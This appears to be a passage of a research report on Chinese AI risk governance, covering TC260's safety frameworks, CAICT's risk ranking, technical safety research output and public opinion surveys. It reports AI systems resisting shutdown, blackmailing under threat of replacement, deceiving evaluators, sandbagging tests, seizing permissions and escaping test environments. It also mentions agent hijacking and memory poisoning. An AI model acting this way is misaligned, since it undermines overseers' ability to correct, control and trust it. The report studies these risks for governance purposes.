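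The university institutes are further from the rule-making and often write for foreigners as well as officials. Tsinghua CISS's report on misuse grew out of meetings in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Fudan University prepared two reports for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. One is the report on superintelligence by Yang and colleagues. Ten of its eleven advisers are academics, and the other, Fan Kefeng, works at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, so the philosophers have at least one contact in the standards system. The second report, Yao (2026), *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, is in English. Its lead author also co-wrote the article that traced existential risk to misaligned goals.

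The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence a pivotal moment for how China governs the most advanced AI, though they expect it to face obstacles at home and tension abroad. The English name puts safety before development, but the Chinese name that CAICT uses, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first and has "research network" in place of "association". CAICT mentions one of its activities, a 2025 conference event on "technical progress and applications".

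CnAISDA may already be losing importance for geopolitical reasons. Geopolitechs expects the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting, to replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 names that organisation as a platform for international cooperation, which fits the prediction.

### Version 1.0: loss of control comes last

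TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half, such as biased data or stolen algorithms, come from the technology itself, and the other half come from its use.

The list has no separate entry for ideology. It mentions "ideological security" once, in an entry on false and harmful content that also covers privacy and copyright. But two frequent subjects of the ideological literature, the "information cocoon" and cognitive warfare, do have their own entries. The entry on cognitive warfare includes the fear that automated accounts will gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power in cyberspace".

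Concern about social stability takes two forms. Faulty AI in finance, energy or transport could harm "socioeconomic security and stability". AI could also upset the "traditional social order" by changing how people think about employment, fertility and education. The second concern is hard to write rules for because it is unclear whether the danger is unemployment, fewer births or social change itself.

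TC260 is much more specific about weapons. It warns that AI could make it far easier for non-experts to design, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help attackers find weaknesses in computer systems. It says developers should keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data, and providers should be able to trace how customers use their systems.

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks and the only one whose title places it "in the future". In this scenario, AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize power from people. Because it includes self-awareness, the scenario is closer to the 2021 article by the Peking University computer scientists than to Wang Yanyu's definition of strong AI, which does not include consciousness.

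The list also includes foreign export restrictions on chips and software, as a "supply chain" risk. These restrictions and self-replicating AI are both threats to *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", though few safety researchers abroad would list them together.

### Version 2.0: jobs, terrorists and the off switch

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a third group, "derivative" risks, which covers wider effects on society. Geopolitechs places this group in version 1.0, but the 2024 text has only two groups. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), also dates the addition to 2025.

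The new group clarified what TC260 meant by social stability. TC260 had earlier referred vaguely to traditional views on employment, but now it predicted a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also feared that reliance on AI would weaken people's ability to learn and think independently, and that they would become emotionally dependent on humanlike systems.

The passage on weapons warned that extremists could obtain dangerous knowledge through AI systems that look up documents. TC260 called this a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". This gives "loss of control" another meaning, because the danger lies in what people learn from an AI system that may be doing exactly what they ask. One proposed remedy, keeping weapons material out of training data, repeats version 1.0 almost word for word.

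The framework now gives much more prominence to loss of human control over AI. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that people should keep the final say at critical stages. TC260 also suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explanation of the framework, considered the attention to existential risk one of its most important changes.

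Ideology remained a priority for the party. Sheehan and Singer describe its focus on "information content risks" as unwavering, and they do not expect the newer concerns to displace it.

### Version 3.0: misbehaviour that has already happened

By September 2026, TC260 no longer treated loss of control as only a future risk. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape their control.

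The risk list has changed accordingly. It now includes behaviour that "deviates from expectations" among the ordinary faults of models, straight after hallucinations, weak safeguards and malicious prompts. A model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. Because the entry does not require a model to be conscious, it is close to Wang Yanyu's definition, though TC260 refers to industry reports rather than philosophy.

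AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, have their own group of risks. Attackers might hijack an agent's goal or poison its memory. An agent with a legitimate goal might also attack another computer system unprompted, which TC260 thinks could cause a large incident without warning. Every cyberattack described in version 1.0 had a human attacker.

In its 2024 statement of principles, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version of the same sentence adds risks to "human survival and development". The committee also wants to study common international guidelines for "catastrophic risks", and one of its five principles is about preventing loss of control, which none of the four principles in the 2024 version covered.

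TC260 has kept its older concerns alongside the catastrophic framing. It still worries that bad training data or malicious prompts will make a model produce illegal information, a category that in China includes much political speech, and it still complains about foreign export controls.

### CAICT's scoring method

The framework does not rank its risks by urgency, but CAICT attempted a ranking in a 58-page report published on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT proposed setting priorities by three variables: the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology.

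| Priority | Typical risk | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Harms already visible in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-aware or uncontrollable AGI | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Experimental uses, or harm of limited scope | Little threat so far |

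CAICT ranks loss of control low but still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation as models improve. The low rank follows from the method, because two of the three variables measure nearly the same thing. An immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so a distant danger scores low on both.

A simpler formula, severity multiplied by probability, could reverse the order. If a data leak has a severity of 1 and a 50% chance of happening, and loss of control has a severity of 10,000 and a 0.1% chance, the leak scores 0.5 and loss of control scores 10. CAICT could fairly object that these figures are guesses and that any remote danger looks urgent if the assumed disaster is large enough, but its own method also requires a judgement of likelihood. CAICT's researchers admit in the January 2026 report that the probability of some events, including the use of AI in biological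 and chemical weapons, is hard to calculate.

The method also leaves out how long a solution would take to develop. A regulator can respond to data leaks after they happen, but finding a way to control a much more capable system might take years of research beforehand. A risk that is unlikely in the near term could therefore still deserve funding now.

CAICT offers little evidence for AI self-awareness. Concordia AI mentions one case where AI agents talked to each other in a non-human language. Programs can exchange data in a compact code without being aware of anything, so the case is weak evidence for or against the risk.

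The evidence on cyberattacks is far better. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, they resisted only 53.7% of the time. Concordia AI was surprised to find nothing on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed those risks.

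### What changed by January 2026

CAICT's January report treats risk mainly as an obstacle to industry. Its researchers write that global attention has moved from "macro" risks to those that hold back business use of AI, citing Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as an example. A year earlier, CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) ("AI Risk Governance Report") had described thinking about risk as increasingly global and forward-looking. But CAICT wrote both reports for industry, so the difference is one of emphasis.

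The January report says more about loss of control than its practical tone suggests. It describes a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, used blackmail in 84% of runs. CAICT groups these results with hallucinations under the heading of controllability, much as TC260 did eight months later.

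CAICT and TC260 seemed to disagree about timing. In November 2025 CAICT gave loss of control a low score for technological maturity, while in September 2026 TC260 saw self-improvement already under way. Models had advanced in the meantime, which may explain much of the difference. But CAICT also answers to the industry ministry, which exists partly to promote companies, while TC260 answers to the internet regulator, which exists partly to control what happens online.

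### The regulator's statement

On 10 September 2026, four days before the release of version 3.0, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks linked to AI. This matters because the regulator has powers that a standards committee lacks.

It also widened the official discussion of weapons. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council's information office had called the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document directly from the central government to stress that combination. The white paper's sections on biological and nuclear weapons did not mention AI.

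Foreign policy may have influenced the timing of the regulator's statement, which came shortly before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump and talks on AI between their governments. The framework's release date is weaker evidence of a diplomatic motive, because TC260 releases a new version every September during the national cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, although it came with an official English translation.

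The table gives examples of how each document treats the main dangers and does not cover everything in the documents. A dash marks a subject that Concordia AI's account does not mention.

| Document | Ideology and content | Social stability | Weapons misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | "Ideological security", cognitive warfare | Industrial failures, changes to social order | Nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Last on the list, in the future |
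| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Content risks still central | Falling demand for labour | Terrorists' access to weapons knowledge | First principle for trustworthy AI |
| CAICT (November 2025) | Tests of compliance with Chinese values | – | Attack code | Medium-low priority |
| CAICT (January 2026) | Harmful output | Job losses, false information | Probability hard to calculate | Shutdown refusal and deception in tests |
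| Regulator's statement (September 2026) | – | – | Biological risks | Flagged |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Illegal output | Effects on social structure | Autonomous cyber weapons | Current model behaviour and a separate principle |

### Named risks and binding duties

China does not regulate loss of control as it regulates political content, though the table could be read that way. The framework does not specify what a particular company must do or what happens if it fails, as a binding duty would. Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow.

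Content rules are binding, unlike the "circuit breakers" recommended in version 2.0. CAICT reminds companies that, besides following the content limits in the 2023 measures, they must complete a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launching a generative AI service, and must label what it produces. A company that ignores these rules can lose access to the market.

Risks named in the framework sometimes become the subject of rules. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. TC260 named emotional dependence as a risk in September 2025, and by January 2026 the regulator had published draft rules for AI companions, which CAICT calls the first systematic rules for such services. The framework may not have prompted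 the draft rules, since lawsuits and news reports about chatbots and teenagers were also drawing attention to the problem.

Loss of control has gained less recognition in official documents. TC260's September 2025 guidelines for responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address the dangers of the most advanced models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. It also reported that a revision of cybersecurity legislation emphasised the importance of AI but created no new obligations for developers.

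Inspectors can enforce a rule only if they can tell whether a company has broken it. They can ask a chatbot a list of political questions and count the bad answers, but a model that can detect a test may behave well only while it is being tested. Poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safety filters are easier to check than a model's intentions. Yet in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On"), Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, says that China urgently needs regular professional testing for these too.

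Existing tests have also narrowed. ChinAI notes that the first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but an update a year later reported only on hallucinations. CAICT observes that foreign tests focus on the most advanced risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on domestic laws, policies and values.

Voluntary pledges partly fill the gap. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed safety commitments that CAICT drew up through an industry alliance, and 18 had published accounts of what they were doing, including research on advanced risks. Such pledges give companies a reason to do this work and let rivals compare their efforts, but each company still decides how much is enough.

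### How much scholars influence policy

Scholars help write these documents, but their participation is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Officials choose whom to invite and may prefer people who already agree with them. A list of acknowledgements does not show who proposed a sentence or who had one removed.

The first three chapters of CAICT's January report, which cover the state of governance and the main risks, have 17 footnotes. They cite foreign governments, AI companies, technical papers and a Chinese security notice, but no articles from Chinese-language journals. The evidence on loss of control comes from Palisade Research, Anthropic and other technical work, not from the philosophers and historians who had been warning about it in Chinese since before ChatGPT. Any influence Chinese social scientists had on the report probably came through meetings.

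Senior scientists have a more visible route into official frameworks. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organises, published a report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with contributions from about 40 experts. They called for international agreement on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", and for emergency procedures to halt dangerous experiments. Ten months later, version 3.0 of the framework referred to risks to "human survival and development" and to common guidelines on catastrophe.

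The similar wording suggests a connection but doesn't show who influenced whom, because experts who write for a regulator's conference have good reason to use the regulator's language. The experts' concerns also did not dominate the conference. Concordia AI found that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety.

Geopolitechs is more sceptical. It argues that academics still debate AI governance intensely, but that the government has grown cautious and many of these debates seem to have little effect on policy. The regulator has avoided new laws and instead relied on yearly updates to the framework. This judgement dates from September 2025, before the draft rules on AI companions, but it fits what has happened to the general AI law that several groups of legal scholars have drafted.

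Those who doubt scholars' influence and those who stress it are partly describing different documents. Adding a danger to a non-binding list commits the government to little, so experts can get one added fairly easily. A law creates costs for companies and divides ministries, so scholars who want stricter rules have a harder task. The clearest case of scholars changing a binding rule remains the 2023 measures on generative AI, which they helped to loosen.

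Zhou Hui, the CASS legal scholar who led one of the draft laws, is among them. In a journal article, Zhou argues that China cannot develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of a particular high-risk technology, with strict conditions to prevent officials from abusing the power. The proposal would turn a fear about superintelligence into a legal power to stop a company's work, which none of the three frameworks does. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

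## Technical safety papers by researchers in China

CAICT's January 2026 report took its evidence on loss of control from technical research, much of it foreign, and its chapters on the subject cited no Chinese-language journals. Researchers in China also do this kind of technical work, but they publish most of it in English, so a CNKI search misses it. China produces the second-most English-language articles on AI safety of any country.

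### What counts as a safety paper

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts English-language articles on AI safety that have at least one author at an organisation in a given country. From 2019 to 2024, China had 6,772 articles, or 12% of the world total. The United States had 11,829 (21%), and Germany was third with 2,588. Output grew by 365% in China over the period, compared with 66% in the United States.

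The Observatory counts an article for a country if at least one author is based there, so an article by nine people in California and one in Beijing counts for both the United States and China. The totals therefore measure participation rather than leadership. The Observatory also ranks organisations, both by all their safety articles and by only the heavily cited ones, which make up about a tenth of the total.

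| Organisation | All safety articles | Citations per article | Heavily cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |

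Tsinghua has a larger number of heavily cited articles than any other organisation in the world. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to compare because it is a network of more than a hundred institutes. Among companies, Tencent (162 articles) and Alibaba (125) are well behind Microsoft (326).

Chinese safety articles are almost as likely as American ones to be heavily cited. The heavily cited group includes 916 of the Chinese articles, or 13.5%, and 13.9% of the American ones. American articles average more citations, 48.1 compared with 35.5, mostly because of a small number of extremely famous papers. Chinese articles are also newer on average, because output grew faster, and have had less time to collect citations.

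Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses a much narrower definition. It covers papers and preprints (papers released before journal review) with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", but only if they concern large general-purpose models or AI models for science. It excludes safety-relevant work on smaller models, research on autonomous weapons, and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's data from theft. It includes research on misuse for cyberattacks or weapons.

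| | Observatory | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety in general | Safety of large models and AI for science |
| Chinese involvement | At least one author at an organisation in China | Substantial contribution from Chinese authors |
| Period | 2019–2024 | April 2023–May 2024 |
| Total | 6,772 | About 130 |
| Monthly average | About 94 | About 10 |

Concordia AI's total and both monthly averages are calculated from the published figures. The real gap is probably wider than the gap between the averages, because the Observatory's figure includes early years when Chinese output was much lower.

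Most of the gap arises because the two sources count papers on different subjects. The Observatory's category probably extends to the reliability of ordinary machine learning in cars and factories, since its ten most productive companies include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances. A Tsinghua paper on helping a self-driving car recognise damaged road signs would fit that category, but Concordia AI would exclude it unless it involved a large model. The Observatory's count is therefore better for judging whether Chinese engineers care about safe machines, and Concordia AI's for finding out how many of them work on the dangers of the most advanced AI.

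Comparing either total with the keyword maps does not show that Chinese scholars care more about AI risk when they write in English, because both totals cover a different subject from Lai's search. Lai searched for articles on AI governance, and "risk governance" appeared in fewer than 1% of them.

### From six papers a month to 57

Concordia AI found an average of six papers a month over the first seven months of its 2024 dataset and nearly 15 a month over the next six. In the 2026 edition of its report, released on 14 July, it reports about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. Monthly output thus nearly quadrupled in about two years, from nearly 15 papers to 57.

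The growth is large enough to be real, but its exact size is uncertain. The 2024 figures are averages over several months, while the later ones are for single months, and computer scientists tend to release papers in bursts around conference deadlines. In addition, many Chinese researchers still worked on small models in 2023, and Concordia AI excluded those papers. As large models became the norm, a paper on the same topic, such as resistance to misleading inputs, was more likely to be counted. State grants for safety research may also have contributed to the growth.

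The number of important research groups rose too. Concordia AI identified 11 in 2024, and the 2026 report has 28, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. To qualify in 2024, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers in the dataset. Those positions usually go to the people who supervise the work. If the threshold stays the same, more groups will meet it as the total number of papers rises, even if none becomes more specialised in safety.

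Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in the 2026 report. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes it as a government-backed institution whose main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry, and safety is not its stated focus. The lab is nevertheless where the state, industry and technical safety research are most closely connected. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the lab, in partnership with Concordia AI, published its own strategy for reducing risk, with test results.

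That partnership means Concordia AI is counting the output of an organisation it works with. It also wants foreigners to take Chinese safety research seriously. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave the first edition of the report to attendees of the British AI Safety Summit in 2023, and its staff briefed Google DeepMind and several American think tanks. None of this makes the counts wrong, and Concordia AI published the dataset and selection rules so that others could check them. But the reports are partly a case for cooperation with China, so their judgements of quality warrant more caution than their counts.

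Paper counts are also a poor guide to what companies do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by the day of release. The companies may have run tests privately.

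Concordia AI's tests of models are less encouraging than its paper counts. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. A country's models can become more dangerous even as it produces more safety research every year, if the models improve faster than the safeguards or developers do not use the research.

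### Subjects shared with foreign research

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a convenient reference point for research abroad. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) explains that more than 100 experts compiled it under Yoshua Bengio, with the involvement of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report groups the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse (such as cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (such as loss of control), and wider effects on society (such as job losses and reduced human autonomy).

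The papers Concordia AI collected mostly concern misuse and malfunctions. Alignment was the most common subject in 2024. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University worked on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising a system more capable than themselves. Chinese researchers were writing papers on that larger problem, known as superalignment, by early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

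Several groups studied "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This could be useful if a model had learned something dangerous about weapons. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, listed an unlearning paper by ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the best safety papers of 2023, so at least some of this work had readers abroad.

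Research on misuse also comes close to Liu Yidong's old worry about destructive knowledge, although the engineers treat the risk as something to measure in a particular model. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China developed a test of whether AI systems for chemistry could be misused. Later papers dealt with safer models for designing proteins (reported by AI Safety in China) and more realistic tests of how much models could help cyberattackers (reported by Concordia AI).

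Chinese researchers also test for behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In 2024, a group at Tianjin University included "power-seeking", "self-awareness" and cooperation with other AI systems in its OpenEval tests. At the time, TC260's official framework still treated such behaviour as a future risk.

In 2024 the weakest area was interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. This was partly because Concordia AI did not count research on smaller models, which included much of the interpretability work. By 2026 Concordia AI was featuring Chinese work on "mechanistic interpretability", which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its network, alongside papers on the security of AI agents.

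Research on the same subject may serve different purposes in China and abroad. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes watermarks (hidden marks in AI-generated content) as a way to trace a model's output and verify what people made. Researchers at Fudan University and at ByteDance have worked on watermarks for text. In China, where companies must label AI-generated content, watermarks also help them obey the law and could help the authorities find the source of a forbidden text. Chinese and foreign papers can be technically identical even when their authors or users have different ideas of harm.

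FLAMES, a set of tests from Shanghai AI Lab, is the clearest case of a specifically Chinese subject. It checks whether a model avoids ordinary harms and whether it respects Chinese values such as harmony. Tianjin researchers studied the related question of whether developers can control how a model's values carry over from one language to another. Foreign researchers also study cultural values in models, but the Chinese work is distinctive in the particular values it covers and in treating them as part of safety.

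Concordia AI's method may overstate the overlap between Chinese and foreign research. It selected papers that fit a definition of frontier risk from the 2023 British summit, then sorted them into categories inspired by the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. A paper on detecting politically forbidden text would count as *anquan* research in China but would probably not enter the dataset. Concordia AI noted that the safety projects of several influential Chinese industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security. The evidence shows that many Chinese researchers work on the same problems as foreign ones, but it cannot show what proportion of Chinese technical work on *anquan* this is.

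The journals also differ in emphasis from the International AI Safety Report. They contain a good deal about jobs, dependence on AI and manipulation, which the report also covers, but much less about technical methods. They also devote many articles to ideological security, which has no heading of its own in the report. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) differs from the journals even more. Its main headings concern how to assess risk and build reliable systems, and it has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

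### Chinese and American documents compared

Two comparisons of US and Chinese documents also find common ground, but they examine different groups of people. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* examines public statements by prominent American and Chinese technical and policy figures. Experts in both countries worried about artificial general intelligence, an intelligence explosion and systems that escape human control. Both countries had also begun to promote cooperation on safety standards.

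A Chinese-language search for "existential risk" will find people who discuss it, however rare they are, so the results can't show how common the concern is. The comparison shows that eminent people in China had raised these dangers in public, which some foreign observers had doubted, but ordinary professors may hold quite different views.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* avoids this problem by starting with documents rather than a particular fear. Its researchers read more than 40 government and company documents in the original languages and coded them using categories adapted from the AGORA policy database. They found the most agreement on topics such as the need for transparent algorithms and reliable systems, the value of involving many kinds of organisation in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

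People can agree on a category while disagreeing about what it includes. An American company that wants to use AI for safety may mean software that detects faults in a power station. A Chinese ministry may mean that too, or it may mean monitoring public opinion to maintain social stability. Diplomats can tolerate this ambiguity because they need subjects to start a conversation and can discover the differences later. It matters more to anyone comparing how the two countries understand risk.

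Both comparisons also leave out most of the academic literature. Their Chinese material comes from well-known individuals, ministries and companies, so neither can explain why ordinary journal articles in Chinese differ from technical papers in English.

### Discipline or readership

That difference may arise because computer scientists write in English and social scientists in Chinese. The leading computer science conferences use English, and a technical paper on unlearning would not suit a Chinese law review. Jiang's searches are consistent with this explanation. Scientists wrote only about 7% of the Chinese-language papers on AI ethics, compared with about half of the AI ethics papers from the EU. As a small example of the split, a 2025 issue of AI Safety in China covered a technical paper on the weaknesses of models that reason about both images and text, alongside Lu Chuanying's article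 on existential risk.

If discipline is the cause, computer scientists should have much the same concerns when they write in Chinese. The 2021 article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues supports this, since it brought Bostrom's arguments into a Chinese engineering journal almost intact. Jiang's results count against discipline as the cause, because scientists and social scientists writing in Chinese worried about broadly similar risks and differed more over solutions. But Jiang's list of topics did not include extinction or ideology, the two subjects on which the disciplines would be most likely to differ.

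The other explanation is that authors choose which danger to emphasize to suit their readers. A scholar might stress human survival to foreigners, who often fund conferences on the subject, and social order to a Chinese editor. Chinese institutions also have reason to present themselves differently abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the state probably backed the China AI Safety and Development Association because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association's different English and Chinese names fit this explanation.

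Yet some of the strongest warnings are written in Chinese for Chinese readers. Zeng Yi called loss of control a central risk in *People's Daily*, and version 3.0 of TC260's framework describes models that deceive their testers. In November 2026, an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article did not call for slower development. Chinese institutions would have no reason to tell party members about catastrophe if they talked about it only to please foreigners.

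Chinese priorities are also visible in the English-language papers. Shanghai AI Lab's researchers included Chinese values in FLAMES, alongside harms that foreign readers would recognise.

Academic discipline therefore better explains why the technical work is in English. It explains less about tone and emphasis among people who could write in either language. For example, Xue Lan, a policy scholar, co-authored an English-language warning about extinction that would be unusual in a Chinese public administration journal. That could reflect the readers, his co-authors or his own exceptional position.

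### Following the same authors in both languages

The most direct test would compare the same people's writing in Chinese and English. This would hold discipline constant, so a consistent difference would suggest that language or readership matters. Neither Zhu nor Jiang made this comparison, and the Observatory excludes Chinese-language work.

Suppose a researcher finds 60 scholars who have written about AI risk in both Chinese and English, and reads one article in each language by every scholar. If 15 scholars mention loss of control in both articles and 34 in neither, only the other 11 provide evidence about the effect of language. If ten of them mention it only in English and one only in Chinese, readership probably matters. With no effect, the 11 would divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen only about 1% of the time. A split of six to five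 would suggest that discipline explains most of the difference between the two literatures.

The researcher would need to compare articles from about the same year, since a scholar who wrote in Chinese in 2020 and in English in 2025 may have changed their mind, and code both articles by the harm they describe, since *anquan* is ambiguous. Even then, a difference between the articles would not show that the authors chose it. A Chinese editor may have removed a passage about the state, or a foreign reviewer may have asked for one about extinction.

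Scholars who publish in both languages also tend to be more senior and better connected abroad than other scholars. The sample would not include, for example, a lecturer at a provincial school of Marxism who writes only in Chinese.

An easier test could include that lecturer. Many Chinese journals print an English abstract beside the Chinese one, which gives a researcher thousands of pairs with the same author, subject and date. Li and Shou's Chinese and English abstracts already differ on whether Chinese output has caught up with the rest of the world. If English abstracts regularly omitted references to ideology or the party that appeared in the Chinese, that would be evidence that someone was adapting the text for foreigners. But that person might be a translator or an editor, and authors may put little effort into English abstracts because few foreigners read them.

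## Surveys and public statements

Surveys offer a different view of Chinese opinion because respondents do not have to satisfy an editor or consider their publication record. But few of the surveys cover catastrophic risk, and the most detailed one on the subject included only students.

### Students at two elite universities

Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students in April 2024, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* They recruited through the universities' "Treehole" forums, which only current students can access, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat. They compared many of the answers with American polls from 2022 and 2023.

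| View | Students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| Developers should pause large AI systems for six months | 35% | 51–61% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |

The students were much less worried about extinction than the Americans, but the size of the gap is unreliable. Elite students differ from the general population in age and education, and most of the American polls date from 2023, when people had recently heard about a well-known open letter calling for a pause. The last row also combines different questions, since the 44% are Americans who thought human extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely.

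The Chinese students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a similar poll.

Corvino and Li asked students which of AI's risks concerned them most. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first choices (27%), and existential risk came second, even though only 17% thought AI could threaten humanity. Some students may have considered extinction unlikely but ranked it first because so much would be at stake.

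Students may have held back, since they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li worried most about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with government policy. But officials would hardly have wanted students to name surveillance as a concern, which suggests that many answered frankly. On the forum LessWrong, someone who apparently helped to run the survey recalled that students seemed relaxed and mostly amused to be asked.

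The survey is good evidence about a group that will produce many of China's future officials and researchers, but it is not representative of the country and predates most official statements on loss of control.

### The wider public

A 2024 survey covered people aged 18 to 69 in every mainland province. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, analysed its 15,149 responses in *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("Chinese Citizens' Perceptions of and Attitudes Toward AI"). About 48% of respondents were equally hopeful and worried about AI in daily life, and 32% were more hopeful than worried. About 83% had confidence in China's AI development.

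The only specific danger in the questionnaire was losing one's own job to AI, which more than 40% of respondents expected. The share was higher in the countryside (49%) than in towns (38%), and higher among people with only primary schooling (47%) than among graduates (34%). Tang and colleagues call this anxiety, but they asked what people expected, not how they felt.

The people most likely to expect AI to take their jobs are thus among the least likely to write journal articles. Unemployment was a minor theme in the articles Zhu read. Journals can underrepresent a worry because of who writes for them, even without censorship.

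A smaller survey covered more risks. In *基于MIMIC模型的生成式人工智能公众风险感知* ("Public Risk Perception of Generative AI Based on the MIMIC Model"), Chen Shu, Zhuang Yue and Qian Yangyang (2025) of Wuhan University of Technology presented 436 people with 12 risks of generative AI, including false information, data leaks, job losses, overdependence, information cocoons, biased output, inequality and threats to national security. The list did not include loss of control or extinction. The closest item was a vaguely worded "ethical risk" that technology would undermine people's status as subjects.

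The respondents were mostly young, urban and well educated, with 78% aged 15 to 35 and 83% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Chen Shu and colleagues found that two groups of risks had the strongest effect on risk perception. The first group was data leaks and job losses, and the second was inequality, national security and gaps in the law.

However, the study measured "risk perception" by how strongly people supported strict government control of AI's safety, technology, users and companies. Its result therefore shows which worries are associated with support for regulation. Someone who feared AI but distrusted regulators would count as seeing little risk.

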